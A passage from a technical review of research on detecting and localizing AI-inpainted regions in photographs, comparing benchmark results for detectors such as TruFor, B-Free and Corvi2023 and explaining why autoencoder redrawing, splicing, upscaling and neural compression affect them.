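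All three detectors depend on a contrast between the fill and its surroundings. A regenerated picture lacks that contrast because the decoder has redrawn both. TruFor's few successes on regenerated pictures are mostly on object masks, which suggests that it sometimes marks a prominent object that happens to be the fill.

CAT-Net scored far below 0.89 in another test. Doi and colleagues ran the released CAT-Net on fills with original backgrounds from TGIF, the earlier version of the same dataset, and measured an average F1 of only 0.23. Their figure for TruFor, 0.80, agrees well with that of Mareen and colleagues. Neither paper explains the gap for CAT-Net, but file handling is a likely cause. If one team's software decoded and re-saved the pictures before the test, most of the compression evidence that CAT-Net needs would have been lost. In that case, the 0.89 applies to files with an intact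 compression history, and CAT-Net could do far worse on a screenshot of the same picture.

### Retraining and its limits

Training a detector on regenerated fills can teach it to find them. Mareen and colleagues retrained TruFor and MMFusion on the regenerated part of TGIF2, and MMFusion's average F1 rose from 0.13 to 0.74. They also retrained each detector on fills from one family of models at a time and tested it on the others.

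They report part of this test as intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and the true mask divided by the area that the two cover together. If a program marks 80 pixels, the true mask has 100 and 60 are in both, the two masks cover 120 pixels between them, so IoU is 0.5 where F1 is 0.67. MMFusion had these scores on regenerated pictures with random masks:

| MMFusion retrained on fills by | IoU on Stable Diffusion 2 | IoU on Stable Diffusion XL | IoU on FLUX.1 dev |
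|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| FLUX.1 (three versions) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| All of them | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

When trained only on Stable Diffusion XL, the program detects that model's fills and almost no others. Training it on all three model families lets it detect fills from all three, but the table gives no evidence that it would detect fills from a fourth.

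TruFor located Stable Diffusion 2's fills better than any other model's when they were spliced. Among regenerated fills, however, they remained the hardest to locate, even after retraining. Mareen and colleagues found that the visual quality of the fills did not explain this and left the question open. Stable Diffusion 2 made the smallest pictures in the dataset, which may have contributed.

Retraining can also teach a detector the wrong pattern. When MMFusion was trained only on object masks, its average IoU was 0.55 on new object masks but 0.42 on random ones. In one example, Stable Diffusion 2 had filled a random rectangle in the background of a tennis picture and visibly changed a sign there. The retrained TruFor missed the sign and marked the player's racket. Its training pictures contained no filled rackets, so it had apparently learned to associate fills with objects in general.

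Detectors need to find fills that consist only of background, because removing a person or a sign leaves this kind of fill. Mareen and colleagues added random masks to MMFusion's training set, which raised its IoU to 0.62 on object masks and 0.70 on random ones. Yan, Zhan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *COCO-Inpaint*, using 258,266 fills by six models. Detectors trained on random boxes and polygons coped better with unfamiliar mask shapes than those trained on object outlines.

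### A third class for rebuilt pixels

In DinoLizer, Doi and colleagues gave redrawn background its own class. With the usual two classes, autoencoder traces appear under both labels, because the redrawn background and the filled area both carry them. The filled area also carries traces of the diffusion model.

With three classes (real, rebuilt and inpainted), the network can learn the autoencoder's traces separately from other features that inpainted areas share. The inpainted class covers pixels with new content, and the rebuilt and inpainted classes together cover all the pixels that changed.

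DinoLizer is built on a version of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, that already had extra training in spotting generated pictures. It classifies squares of 14 by 14 pixels. Shrinking a large photograph to fit the network would destroy fine traces, so DinoLizer slides a window of 504 by 504 pixels across it in steps of 128 and adds up the results. A pixel near the centre can fall inside 16 windows.

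DinoLizer averaged an F1 of 0.64 across nine test sets, and TruFor came second with 0.41. Most of the lead comes from pictures with rebuilt backgrounds. On the four test sets of these pictures, DinoLizer averaged about 0.60 and TruFor about 0.25. On the five with original backgrounds, the averages were 0.67 and 0.54. TruFor scored higher on TGIF, with 0.80 to DinoLizer's 0.68.

The third class accounts for a small part of this. With everything else unchanged, the two-class version of DinoLizer scored 0.60, so the extra class added 0.04. Much of the rest probably comes from training data. DinoLizer was trained on 309,000 pictures rebuilt or filled by Stable Diffusion 2.1 and another 118,000 from TGIF, while TruFor ran as released, without training on regenerated fills. On one of the test sets, DinoLizer's score stayed steady as JPEG quality fell from 100 to 40, which is unusual for a localization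 program, but added noise lowered it sharply.

### A fingerprint of the generator

Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos (2026), in *DiffusionPrint*, kept TruFor and MMFusion but replaced Noiseprint++, the noise map that both use. Noiseprint++ captures traces of the camera, and few of these remain after full regeneration. Their measurements also show that rebuilding a real patch through an autoencoder removes much of its finest detail, leaving it close to generated patches. A test that simply looks for missing detail would therefore flag the whole frame.

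Their network therefore has to learn which differences to ignore. It trains on pairs of 64-by-64-pixel patches and learns to give both patches in a pair similar outputs. One kind of pair matches a patch from a real photograph with the same patch after one of three models has rebuilt it, which teaches the network to disregard rebuilding. The other kind comes from a fully generated picture. The model that generated the picture refills part of it, and the old and new patches from that place form a pair because both carry that model's traces. The network also learns to separate each generated patch from the 512 real patches whose outputs are currently most similar to its own, and each real patch from the 512 most similar generated ones.

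A simple classifier on top of this network distinguished real patches from generated ones with 88% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The test patches came from 25 generators, and the network had been trained on output from three of them.

The new map, used inside TruFor retrained on object masks only, raised F1 from 0.46 to 0.74 on FLUX.1 dev with random masks and from 0.62 to 0.85 on FLUX.1 schnell. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 with random masks, F1 rose only from 0.23 to 0.25, which is still close to useless. In some of the failures that Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos show, the detector again flagged prominent objects that nobody had filled.

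They also repeated the experiment with a network that had never seen FLUX.1, and F1 on FLUX.1 dev with random masks was still 0.68. They take this as evidence that the signal transfers to unseen kinds of model, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because the full TruFor detector was still retrained on TGIF2's regenerated pictures, including those from FLUX.1. The experiment shows only that the noise map needs no FLUX.1 examples.

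### Whole-image detectors

Detectors that classify a whole picture can use the traces of regeneration that cause localization programs to fail. Mareen and colleagues tested 17 of these detectors on regenerated pictures only, because they consistently miss spliced fills. Eleven reached an AUC above 0.8 on Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL or both. With object masks, B-Free scored 1.00 on both models but 0.85 to 0.88 on the three FLUX.1 models. With random masks, its FLUX.1 scores fell to between 0.77 and 0.82.

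PatchCraft did best on FLUX.1, with 0.90 to 0.95, but it looks vulnerable to compression. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) lists results for the earlier TGIF dataset, in which PatchCraft's AUC on Stable Diffusion 2 fell from 0.98 to 0.66 at JPEG quality 80 and to 0.60 at quality 60. Most pictures online have undergone similar compression at least once.

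Pandolfini and colleagues tested detectors on 337,272 filled pictures and 30,620 real ones from three datasets, including TGIF and TGIF2. They trained three detectors on entirely generated pictures, with no examples of inpainting. The best one, based on the image network DINOv3, had an AUC of 0.96 on TGIF's regenerated Stable Diffusion 2 pictures and 0.92 on those from Stable Diffusion XL. Its AUC on TGIF dropped to 0.69 when the spliced pictures were included.

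One of their tables appears to contradict this, giving a lower score for "full regeneration" (0.60) than for "masked inpainting" (0.71). But they grouped the fills by model, and put Firefly under full regeneration although Photoshop splices its output. The table compares families of models and is poor evidence about the two kinds of output.

### Fill size

In tests by Pandolfini and colleagues, the detectors' performance depended heavily on how much of the picture the fill covered. All three were close to guessing when it covered less than 5%, and they improved substantially only above 20%. The DINOv3 detector needed a fill of about 65% to do as well as it did on entirely generated pictures, and the DINOv2 detector needed more than 80%.

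| Model that made the fill | Average share of the picture | AUC of the DINOv3 detector |
|---|---|---|
| LaMa, MAT, BrushNet, PowerPaint | 56.4% | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 36.9% | 0.83 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 9.8% | 0.67 |
| Adobe Firefly | 5.5% | 0.43 |
| FLUX.1 (three versions) | 5.5% | 0.41 to 0.45 |

Pandolfini and colleagues attribute the low scores for Firefly and FLUX.1 partly to the quality of these newer models. But the scores follow the same order as the fill sizes, so the table can't separate the effect of model quality from that of fill size. Fill size can't fully explain the scores either, because a fill too small to notice should give an AUC of 0.5. A score of 0.43 means that the detector tended to rate the filled pictures as more likely genuine than the real ones, so some other difference between the filled and real pictures must have affected the scores.

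*NeXT-IMDL* (2025), a benchmark of 558,269 edits by 32 tools, gives a reason why whole-image detectors miss small fills. These detectors look for weak traces spread over the entire frame, but most of a locally edited frame is authentic, and the signal from the authentic area masks the signal from the fill. Five such detectors averaged between 0.58 and 0.69 on fills by ten removal tools, where random guessing scores 0.5.

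Localization programs avoid some of this dilution by judging each area separately, but their accuracy depends on the fill sizes they trained on. *NeXT-IMDL* sorts its edits into three bands by area. After training on the largest fills, MaskCLIP, the strongest localization program in the benchmark, had an F1 of 0.72 on that band and 0.11 on the smallest. After training on the smallest fills, it had an F1 of 0.34 on them and 0.02 on the largest. No single training band worked for all three. Small fills are hard for every method so far, including the sensor test, because they contain too few pixels for it to work.

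### AI upscaling

Many people use AI to enlarge or sharpen photographs without meaning to hide anything. Mareen and colleagues tested how this affects evidence of splicing. They enlarged spliced images by a factor of two or four with Real-ESRGAN, a popular free program that generates fine detail as it enlarges, then shrank them back to their original size. For comparison, they did the same with ordinary resizing.

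Ordinary resizing only slightly lowered the F1 scores of the three good localization programs. MMFusion's, for instance, fell from 0.69 to 0.65. Upscaling with Real-ESRGAN lowered their average F1 scores by between 0.51 and 0.80, from starting values of 0.87, 0.78 and 0.69. Real-ESRGAN redraws every pixel, so it has the same effect on a splice as full regeneration, and it can be used without access to the model that made the fill.

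Scores for whole-image detectors fell less evenly. PatchCraft dropped from 0.95 to about 0.5 on regenerated pictures, while B-Free dropped from 0.92 to 0.86 at double size and 0.84 at four times. A detector that still flags images after upscaling may be of little help in checking a label, though. Mareen and colleagues cite earlier work in which such detectors flagged authentic photographs after a generative program had processed them without changing the scene. The detectors were correct about the processing, but the photographs contained no fill.

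### What people notice

In *SAGI*, Giakoumoglou, Karageorgiou and colleagues asked 42 people to judge 1,000 pictures, half authentic and half filled. Participants viewed the pictures in batches of 20, and each picture received three to five judgements. The fills came from a dataset of 95,839 that the researchers had made with several models, using prompts that a language model wrote to suit each scene.

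The participants recognised 54.9% of the filled pictures. Before the study, GPT-4o, a model that can read images, had sorted the fills into two equal groups, convincing and unconvincing. People recognised 73.7% of the unconvincing fills and 35.2% of the convincing ones. The abstract of *SAGI* describes this as a drop from 74% to 35% after applying the method, but the two figures come from different fills, not from the same fills before and after. The method's contribution was to tell the two groups apart.

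GPT-4o sorts the fills by first judging each filled picture alone and rejecting obvious failures. It then compares each remaining picture with its original twice, in opposite orders, and judges which looks more realistic. A fill counts as convincing if GPT-4o prefers it at least once or calls the two equal both times.

People were even worse at locating the fill. Their outlines averaged an IoU of 0.40 on the unconvincing fills and 0.13 on the convincing ones. These figures cover only filled pictures, so they don't measure how often participants suspected a genuine photograph.

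In two of these studies, more attractive fills were slightly easier to detect, which suggests that a fill can look good without matching its surroundings. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues ranked fills by an automatic aesthetic score, people recognised 61.3% of the higher-scoring half and 48.4% of the other. In TGIF2, aesthetic scores had a weak positive correlation with localization performance, with coefficients of roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

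### Unfamiliar tools and photographs

Retraining on SAGI's fills greatly improved the localization programs. TruFor's IoU rose from 0.20 to 0.72 on regenerated pictures and from 0.40 to 0.87 on spliced ones. Giakoumoglou and colleagues then tested the retrained programs on photographs from a different collection, with prompts written by a different language model. TruFor's overall score stayed at about 0.65, but CAT-Net's fell from 0.69 to 0.23. The tools that made the fills were largely the same, so the change in photographs and prompts was enough to undo most of the benefit of CAT-Net's retraining.

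Several of the benchmarks are weaker tests because they draw on the same photographs. TGIF2, COCO-Inpaint and the dataset that Doi and colleagues made for DinoLizer use only MS-COCO pictures, which also appear in DinoLizer's training set and in eight of its nine test sets. These are old Flickr photographs, at most 1,024 pixels wide in TGIF2, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a detector will work on a new picture from a phone.

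After training on all six models in COCO-Inpaint, a detector called IML-ViT classified 99% to 100% of pictures correctly as filled or genuine, but it may have learned to recognise processed files rather than the fill itself. The genuine pictures were the original MS-COCO files, whereas the researchers had cropped the others before a model processed them. Yan and colleagues found that the detectors generalised poorly to models outside the training set, which fits that explanation but would also follow if each model leaves different traces.

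*NeXT-IMDL* also varies the kind of edit. When trained on added objects, MaskCLIP had an IoU of 0.57 to 0.80 on other additions but averaged only about 0.02 on removals. Training on removals transferred better, averaging roughly 0.33 on removals, 0.27 on replacements and 0.22 on additions. A plausible reason is that a removal leaves no new object to find, so the detector has to learn traces of the filling. These scores are still low, and someone checking an unlabelled picture does not know which kind of edit to expect.

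### Edits by instruction alone

More and more people edit pictures by typing a request to a chatbot, without drawing a mask. The model then determines what changes, and a benchmark has no mask to show which area was edited. Comparing the result with the original doesn't identify that area if the model redraws the whole frame, because the two images differ almost everywhere.

*NeXT-IMDL* includes seven research editors that work from text alone, and 500 edits each from two commercial ones, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. It uses these nine editors only to test whole-image detection. It tests localization on commercial tools with 500 edits each from Photoshop and the Chinese services Meitu and Doubao, all with masks.

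Detectors do not transfer well between text-only and mask-based editing. When trained on one of the benchmark's training groups, the detector FreqNet scored about 0.97 on three text-only editors but only 0.50 to 0.52 on six mask-based tools. Text-only editors may leave traces across the entire frame, which a detector can learn easily, but learning them does not help it detect a small fill in an otherwise authentic photograph.

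Doi and colleagues localized edits made by two open instruction-following models, FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen Image Edit. They chose an object in advance, had the model remove or replace it, and used the object's outline as the true mask. Pooled across these two models and older inpainting models, the F1 score was 0.72 where the background was original and 0.53 where the model had rebuilt it. Both scores rest on the assumption that the models changed only what the researchers had asked them to change.

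Mareen and colleagues leave editors that work without masks, including FLUX.2 and ChatGPT's image generator, to future work. None of these benchmarks includes a localization score for any commercial editor that works from an instruction alone.

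## Experiments that isolate what detectors respond to

A benchmark score measures how often a detector is right, but not which feature of the picture led to its result. If the detector responds to something that usually accompanies a fill but also occurs without one, its result is poor evidence for or against a label. To find out what a detector responds to, researchers change one thing in a picture at a time and check whether the result changes.

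### The Inpainting Exchange study

Nebioglu and colleagues built 30,000 sets of three pictures: a real photograph, an edited version in which the model regenerated the whole image while filling the masked area, and a copy of that version with the original pixels restored outside the mask. They call this restoration Inpainting Exchange. Both edited pictures contain the same generated content inside the mask, so a detector that responds to that content should treat them alike.

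The photographs came from four public collections of portraits, street scenes, indoor rooms and general pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.4, OpenJourney and Kandinsky 2.2 generated the fills. About half the masks covered less than 5% of the frame, and three quarters covered no more than 20%. All three versions went through the same JPEG procedure, so detectors could not tell them apart by file format.

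Nebioglu and colleagues then ran 14 published detectors and two commercial services, Hive Moderation and Sightengine, on real photographs mixed with equal numbers of fills. (The commercial services limit requests, so each judged only 1,000 images.)

| Detector | Accuracy, regenerated fills | Accuracy, spliced fills | Share of spliced fills caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% | 11.4% |
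| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% | 19.5% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% | 64.9% |
| C2P-CLIP | 69.6% | 56.2% | 38.1% |
| UnivFD | 55.2% | 55.0% | 15.4% |
| Hive Moderation | 91.4% | 54.8% | 10.2% |
| Sightengine | 92.6% | 55.5% | 12.0% |

Across all 16 systems, detectors that performed better on regenerated fills tended to drop further on spliced ones. UnivFD's performance barely dropped because it had detected only 16% of the regenerated fills.

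Hive Moderation's accuracy was 55%, close to chance, because it missed nine in ten spliced fills. But 94% of the pictures it flagged in that test did contain one. A flag from such a service is therefore useful evidence of a fill, although a pass is almost no evidence that a picture has none.

The results also apply to ordinary editing. On unmodified output from Photoshop's Generative Fill, Corvi2023 scored 58.1% and B-Free 82.9%, close to their scores on the study's own spliced images. Corvi2023 will usually miss such edits even when the user isn't trying to deceive anyone.

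### Content, background and seam

A spliced fill has a different background from a regenerated one, but it also has a seam where the two sets of pixels meet, which may cause the detectors' errors. To separate these causes, Nebioglu and colleagues compared six versions of a picture, including fills by RePaint, an older model that works directly on pixels, without an autoencoder.

| Version | Generated content | Redrawn background | Seam | Flagged by Corvi2023 |
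|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | no | no | no | 1% |
| Real photograph after the autoencoder alone | no | yes | no | 91% |
| Real content pasted into a redrawn background | no | yes | yes | 88% |
| Regenerated fill | yes | yes | no | 89% |
| Spliced fill | yes | no | yes | 11% |
| Fill by RePaint | yes | no | no | 10% |

Corvi2023 flagged the versions with a redrawn background, including photographs with no fill, and the seam made almost no difference. A detector that responded to generated content would instead have flagged the regenerated, spliced and RePaint fills and passed the rest.

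Other detectors also flagged real photographs that had been through the autoencoder. DDA flagged 94% of them, C2P-CLIP 68% and SPAI 61%. Judging by their precision and recall, C2P-CLIP also flags about 26% of untouched photographs and SPAI about 42%, so the autoencoder explains less of their behaviour than of DDA's.

Nebioglu and colleagues also tested detectors on only the background or only the filled area. On backgrounds from regenerated pictures, Corvi2023 was 94.9% accurate, slightly better than on whole pictures. On filled areas alone, it scored about 75% whether the fill had been regenerated or spliced, and a CLIP-based detector scored 87%. So the generated pixels do contain evidence, but a detector that judges the whole picture mostly misses it.

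This could help verify a label that gives the fill's location, because a checker could crop the picture to that area before running a detector. But the background of a spliced fill is copied from the original, so detectors should score almost exactly 50% on it. The reported scores range from 43% to 62%, so something else differed between the two sets, and the same error may make the scores for filled areas inexact.

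### People and the redrawn background

Nebioglu and colleagues also asked 153 people to judge 20 pictures each, one at a time and with no time limit. The participants recognised 63.8% of the regenerated fills and 56.2% of the spliced ones. They called only 28.4% of the genuine photographs edited, about half the rate for spliced fills, so the study is too pessimistic when it describes the 56.2% figure as close to guessing.

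The drop depended on what the background showed. In portraits where the fill lay away from the face, recognition fell from 70.6% to 55.1% when the original pixels outside the fill were restored. In indoor scenes without faces, it fell by only 0.6 percentage points. Redrawing can slightly distort a face, and people notice faces, so some participants were probably reacting to damage outside the fill.

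Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, tested 59 people on pictures edited with FLUX.1 Fill, with the original pixels restored outside the mask. Participants judged 841 of 1,704 edited pictures correctly (49%). The new object's plausibility in the scene mattered more than its size. An implausible edit, such as a toaster in place of a dog, roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. Webcam eye tracking, which is imprecise, suggested that participants had looked at the edited area in 81% of these trials. If so, most misses were failures to recognise the edit after seeing it.

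People find wholly generated pictures no easier to identify. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people averaged 54% accuracy when telling real photographs from Midjourney pictures chosen to be difficult.

### Why an autoencoder changes the whole picture

Nebioglu and colleagues attribute the detectors' behaviour to the loss of sensor noise. They treat a photograph $x$ as a scene $s$ plus random noise $n$. The encoder's code $z$ can hold the scene but not the noise, so the decoder cannot recover the photograph's original noise. If the decoder is trained to minimise squared error, its best output is the average of all photographs that share the same code, written $\mathbb{E}[x \mid z]$. The noise varies between these photographs, so it cancels out in the average.

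A standard identity gives the size of the loss:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[x \mid z]) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(x \mid z)]$$

A pixel's total variance across photographs is the sum of the variance that comes from the code and the variance that doesn't. The decoder's output keeps only the first part. Suppose a pixel's brightness varies between scenes with a variance of 400 and noise adds 4. The decoder keeps 400 of the 404, a difference too small to notice. But on a plain wall almost all the fine detail is noise, so the decoder removes nearly everything that distinguishes a camera's pixels from a smooth surface.

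The decoder alters every pixel in the frame. In the study, passing a photograph through the autoencoder without any filling accounted for 97% of the change in the background's frequency spectrum, and the diffusion steps added less than 2%. Restoring the original background pixels removes that change.

The assumption about squared error is the weak point in this argument. Developers also train modern autoencoders to produce sharp, natural-looking texture, so a decoder can add false detail as well as lose real detail. Nebioglu and colleagues acknowledge this and find that reconstruction errors still concentrate in fine detail in two newer models, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1.

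Averaging also doesn't explain the grid of bright spots in the spectra of regenerated pictures. Other researchers attribute the grid to the way a decoder enlarges its code. Corvi2023 may respond to the grid, to the missing noise or to both. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because restoring the background removes the grid and brings back the noise at the same time.

The trace, whatever it is exactly, is weaker in newer models. FLUX.1 can reproduce a background more faithfully than Stable Diffusion 1.4 because it stores 16 numbers for each cell of the code instead of four. Corvi2023 scored 95.1% on regenerated fills from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 91.7% on those from Stable Diffusion XL and 88.2% on those from FLUX.1 Fill. It scored 54.8% on fills from RePaint, which leaves the background untouched.

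### What the accuracy bound rules out

Nebioglu and colleagues go on to derive a limit on every possible detector. Suppose that half the pictures are real and half contain a fill, and that a detector flags every picture in some set $A$. Let $P_{\text{real}}(A)$ and $P_{\text{fill}}(A)$ be the shares of real and filled pictures that fall in $A$. The detector is right about the filled pictures inside the set and the real ones outside it, so

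$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left[P_{\text{fill}}(A) - P_{\text{real}}(A)\right]$$

Corvi2023 flagged 11.4% of spliced fills and 0.5% of real photographs in this test. The difference is 0.109, which gives the accuracy of 55.4% in the table. The best possible detector chooses the set that makes the difference as large as it can be. That maximum is the total variation distance, $TV$, between the two kinds of picture, and therefore

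$$\text{Acc}^* = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,TV$$

This formula is exact, but nobody knows the total variation distance between real and filled photographs. The study replaces it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, another measure of how much two distributions differ. A result called Pinsker's inequality says that $TV$ is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, and so

$$\text{Acc}^* \le \tfrac12 + \sqrt{D/8}$$

$D$ is the sum of two terms, one for how unusual the background is and one for how unusual the fill is given the surrounding background. Restoring the original background makes the first term zero. If $D$ also falls, so does the upper limit on accuracy.

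Restoring the background can, however, increase the part of the divergence that comes from the fill, because generated pixels without camera noise now sit next to real pixels that have it. The proof therefore assumes that the background's part was larger than this increase. Nebioglu and colleagues report that this holds for masks up to about 80% of the frame, which covers 99% of their pictures. Larger masks leave little background to restore, so the two kinds of output are nearly the same. The divergence between distributions of whole photographs is too complex to measure directly, so any check of this assumption has to use a simplified description of the pictures.

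Even where the assumption holds, the reduced limit on detector accuracy may still be too high to rule anything out. The limit reaches 100% when $D$ is 2. If restoring the background cut $D$ from 18 to 8, the limit would only fall from 200% to 150%. Values of $D$ this large are plausible. A fill covering 4% of a 512 by 512 picture has about 10,500 pixels, so an average contribution of only 0.0002 per pixel would bring $D$ to about 2. A smaller $D$ also doesn't guarantee a smaller $TV$, so the accuracy of the best possible detector might not fall at all.

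In the study's own results, B-Free reached 84.7% accuracy on spliced fills after further training on them. By the exact formula, the total variation distance in this benchmark must therefore be at least about 0.69, whereas detection would be impossible only at zero. The theory explains why one source of evidence disappears, but not how much evidence remains.

### Why localization programs do better on spliced fills

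These results are compatible with TGIF2, where Mareen and colleagues found that the best localization programs outline spliced fills well but fail on regenerated ones. Those programs rely on a contrast within the picture. Restoring the background creates that contrast but also removes the signs of redrawing that whole-image detectors use.

Like compression history and camera noise, the traces left by demosaicing can supply the contrast. A camera sensor records one colour at each pixel, and demosaicing software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. This leaves regular correlations that a splice interrupts. *Seeing the Edit* (2026) describes a program called PIM that uses these correlations.

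Nebioglu and colleagues write that methods based on the sensor noise fingerprint succeed on regenerated fills and fail on spliced ones. That is right for methods that test only whether the fingerprint is present in the picture as a whole. The block-by-block test of Chen and colleagues gives the opposite result, because the blocks that fail it can locate a fill only if the rest of the picture still carries the fingerprint.

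These explanations don't cover every case. *Seeing the Edit* reports that existing detectors, run as released, score close to chance on edits made from a written instruction, even though the editors regenerate the whole image. Some of these editors may leave traces that were absent from the detectors' training data. Nebioglu and colleagues also didn't run TruFor, CAT-Net or any similar program on their pictures, so the comparison with TGIF2 is between different photographs, models and files.

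If real and filled images were saved differently, a detector can tell them apart by file format. Saving them all the same way prevents this, but parts of a single image may still differ in compression. If the original photograph was already a JPEG, the restored background has been compressed twice and the fill only once. Saving the image again can weaken that difference, which is a likely reason for CAT-Net's uneven scores on spliced fills.

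Uluirmak and Kurban (2026), in *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement*, found a file-format confound in their own benchmark, BG-REAL. The benchmark pairs edited photographs with controls that went through the same processing without any change of content. In the first release, the untouched photographs were stored losslessly, but most of the edited ones and all the controls were stored as JPEG. A simple classifier that used only file properties, such as format and size, flagged 30% of the untouched photographs and every control, so part of what had looked like a response to processing was a response to file format.

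After all versions of a photograph were given the same format and JPEG quality, the file classifier flagged 89% of the untouched photographs and 90% of the controls, so it could no longer separate them. On small local edits in the new release, TruFor's F1 was 0.27, compared with 0.75 on spliced fills in TGIF2. The editing tools and image sizes also differ, so file handling can explain only part of the gap.

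### Real photographs that detectors flag

Corvi2023 flagged 91% of real photographs after they were passed through an autoencoder, and similar processing happens outside laboratories. Mandelli, Bestagini and Tubaro (*When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content*, 2024) passed about 1,000 photographs of faces through the autoencoders of four Stable Diffusion models. A detector trained on real and generated faces classified the great majority of the results as synthetic, though every picture still showed a real person. They worry mainly that a moderator or investigator will dismiss a photograph of real abuse as computer-generated.

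They also found a way to tell such copies from fully generated pictures. The spectrum of a redrawn photograph closely resembles that of a real one, except for peaks caused by the autoencoder, while fully generated pictures usually have energy spread more widely. They trained one network to separate real pictures from synthetic ones and another to sort the synthetic ones into redrawn photographs and fully generated pictures. They report that this works even after compression and resizing. However, a photograph with a regenerated fill belongs to neither group, and labelling it "redrawn" would not show whether its content had changed.

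Neural compression could make such false alarms common. JPEG AI, an international standard published in February 2025, uses one neural network to encode a picture and another to decode it, much like the autoencoder in an image model. Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024), in *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, compressed real photographs at several strengths and ran nine detectors on them. Compression strength is given in bits per pixel. An uncompressed colour picture uses 24, so 0.12 means a file 200 times smaller.

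| Real photographs flagged as synthetic | Original files | 0.12 bits per pixel | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 0% | 97% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Least affected detector | 1% | 16% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Most affected detector | 13% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% |

The pictures still scored well on standard measures of visual quality, so poor quality doesn't explain why detectors flagged them. Corvi2023 works again when compression is moderate, but the most affected detector is useless even at 1 bit per pixel.

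Ordinary JPEG mostly has the opposite effect. It hides the traces of generation, so detectors miss more synthetic pictures, but most detectors' false alarm rates stay level or fall. A checker therefore can't assume that a detector will behave the same way on the new format as it does on JPEG files.

JPEG AI compression also made it harder for detectors to locate edits. On conventional forgeries, TruFor's F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.37 at the strongest setting, and MMFusion's from 0.70 to 0.31. Both programs missed parts of the altered areas and marked untouched areas as altered. Cannas and colleagues retrained one whole-image detector with JPEG AI versions of a fifth of its training pictures, which partly reduced its false alarms, from 96% to 65% at the strongest setting and from 32% to 16% at 1 bit per pixel.

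AI enhancement causes the same problem as neural compression, because some upscalers also redraw every pixel. In all these cases the detector correctly identifies that a neural network processed the photograph, and its result is wrong only if taken to mean that somebody filled part of it.

### B-Free and what its training removes

Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, tried to remove such shortcuts through their choice of training pictures. They point out that by 2013 researchers had noticed that the forged and untouched pictures in a well-known collection had different JPEG qualities. A detector can also learn differences in subject matter if its real and fake training pictures show different things.

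The B-Free detector is trained on fakes made from real photographs. Stable Diffusion 2.1's inpainting model redraws each photograph with an empty mask, so the content stays the same and the main difference is the trace the model leaves. Other versions replace one object, and each version also has a copy with the original background restored. The 51,517 photographs produced 309,102 fakes, six for each.

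Guillaro and colleagues trained the same network on different sets of pictures. When the fakes matched the real pictures only in their captions, average accuracy on unfamiliar generators and social media pictures was 61.9%. Using redrawn versions of the real photographs as fakes raised accuracy to 81.4%, adding filled versions raised it to 92.2%, and adding further variations raised it to 96.4%. AUC rose much less, from 0.935 to 0.993. The network already ranked most fakes above real pictures, so the main gain for anyone who needs a verdict was that the standard cut-off now separated the two groups more accurately.

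The fakes with restored backgrounds probably explain why B-Free did so much better than the others on spliced fills. Nebioglu and colleagues sorted its results by mask size:

| Share of the picture covered by the mask | Regenerated fills caught | Spliced fills caught |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 95% | 51% |
| 10–20% | 98% | 65% |
| 20–40% | 99.5% | 90% |
| Over 40% | 100% | 99% |

B-Free's 51% is the share of fills it caught, though the paper describes it as chance. B-Free flags only about 2% of real photographs, so in a set with equal numbers of real photographs and small spliced fills, about 96% of its flags would be correct. If it did not flag an image, the chance that the image contained a fill would fall from 50% to about 33%. B-Free does much better than Corvi2023, but not well enough to show that an unlabelled picture contains no fill.

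Further training on spliced fills raised the share of small ones that B-Free caught from 56% to 65%, but its accuracy was only 61% on spliced fills from FLUX.1, which it had not seen. Training on regenerated fills lowered its accuracy on spliced ones from 81% to 63%, presumably because it learned to rely on the redrawn background again.

B-Free's design has a more basic limit. Its training set labels a redrawn photograph as fake even when the content is unchanged. This removes shortcuts based on format and subject, but it also teaches the network to look for the autoencoder's trace. That is sensible for detecting wholly generated pictures.

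Uluirmak and Kurban measured the effect on edited photographs. At the cut-off they chose for the benchmark, B-Free flagged 35% of untouched photographs and 94% of controls with an autoencoder-processed background and no new content. (The 35% is far above the 2% in the other study, partly because the cut-offs differed.) They also compared the unedited controls with photographs in which one object had been removed or inserted. B-Free scored the control as more artificial in 89% of pairs, an AUC of 0.113.

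### Training with matched controls

The same controls can also be used in training. Uluirmak and Kurban trained detectors on groups of three images: an edited photograph, its control and the untouched original. For some detectors they added two penalties. One applies if the edited photograph doesn't score clearly above its control, and the other if the control scores differently from the original. Together, the penalties push the network to ignore processing that doesn't change the content.

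Training on the benchmark produced most of the improvement, even without the penalties. Mesorch, a localization program retrained this way, caught 88% of the edited pictures and flagged 7% of the autoencoder controls. It did much worse on small local edits, where its AUC against the controls was 0.78. The penalties raised that AUC to 0.86, but the F1 for outlining the same edits fell from 0.44 to 0.34, with large differences between training runs.

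Edits by models outside the training set also remained difficult to detect. For backgrounds made by one such model, FLUX.1 Fill, Mesorch's AUC against the matching controls was 0.84 without the penalties and 0.87 with them. The benchmark includes no commercial editors, and the false alarm rates apply only to the kinds of processing that the researchers included as controls. Researchers would need to add a control for each new phone format or enhancement tool to measure how often the detector mistakes it for an edit.

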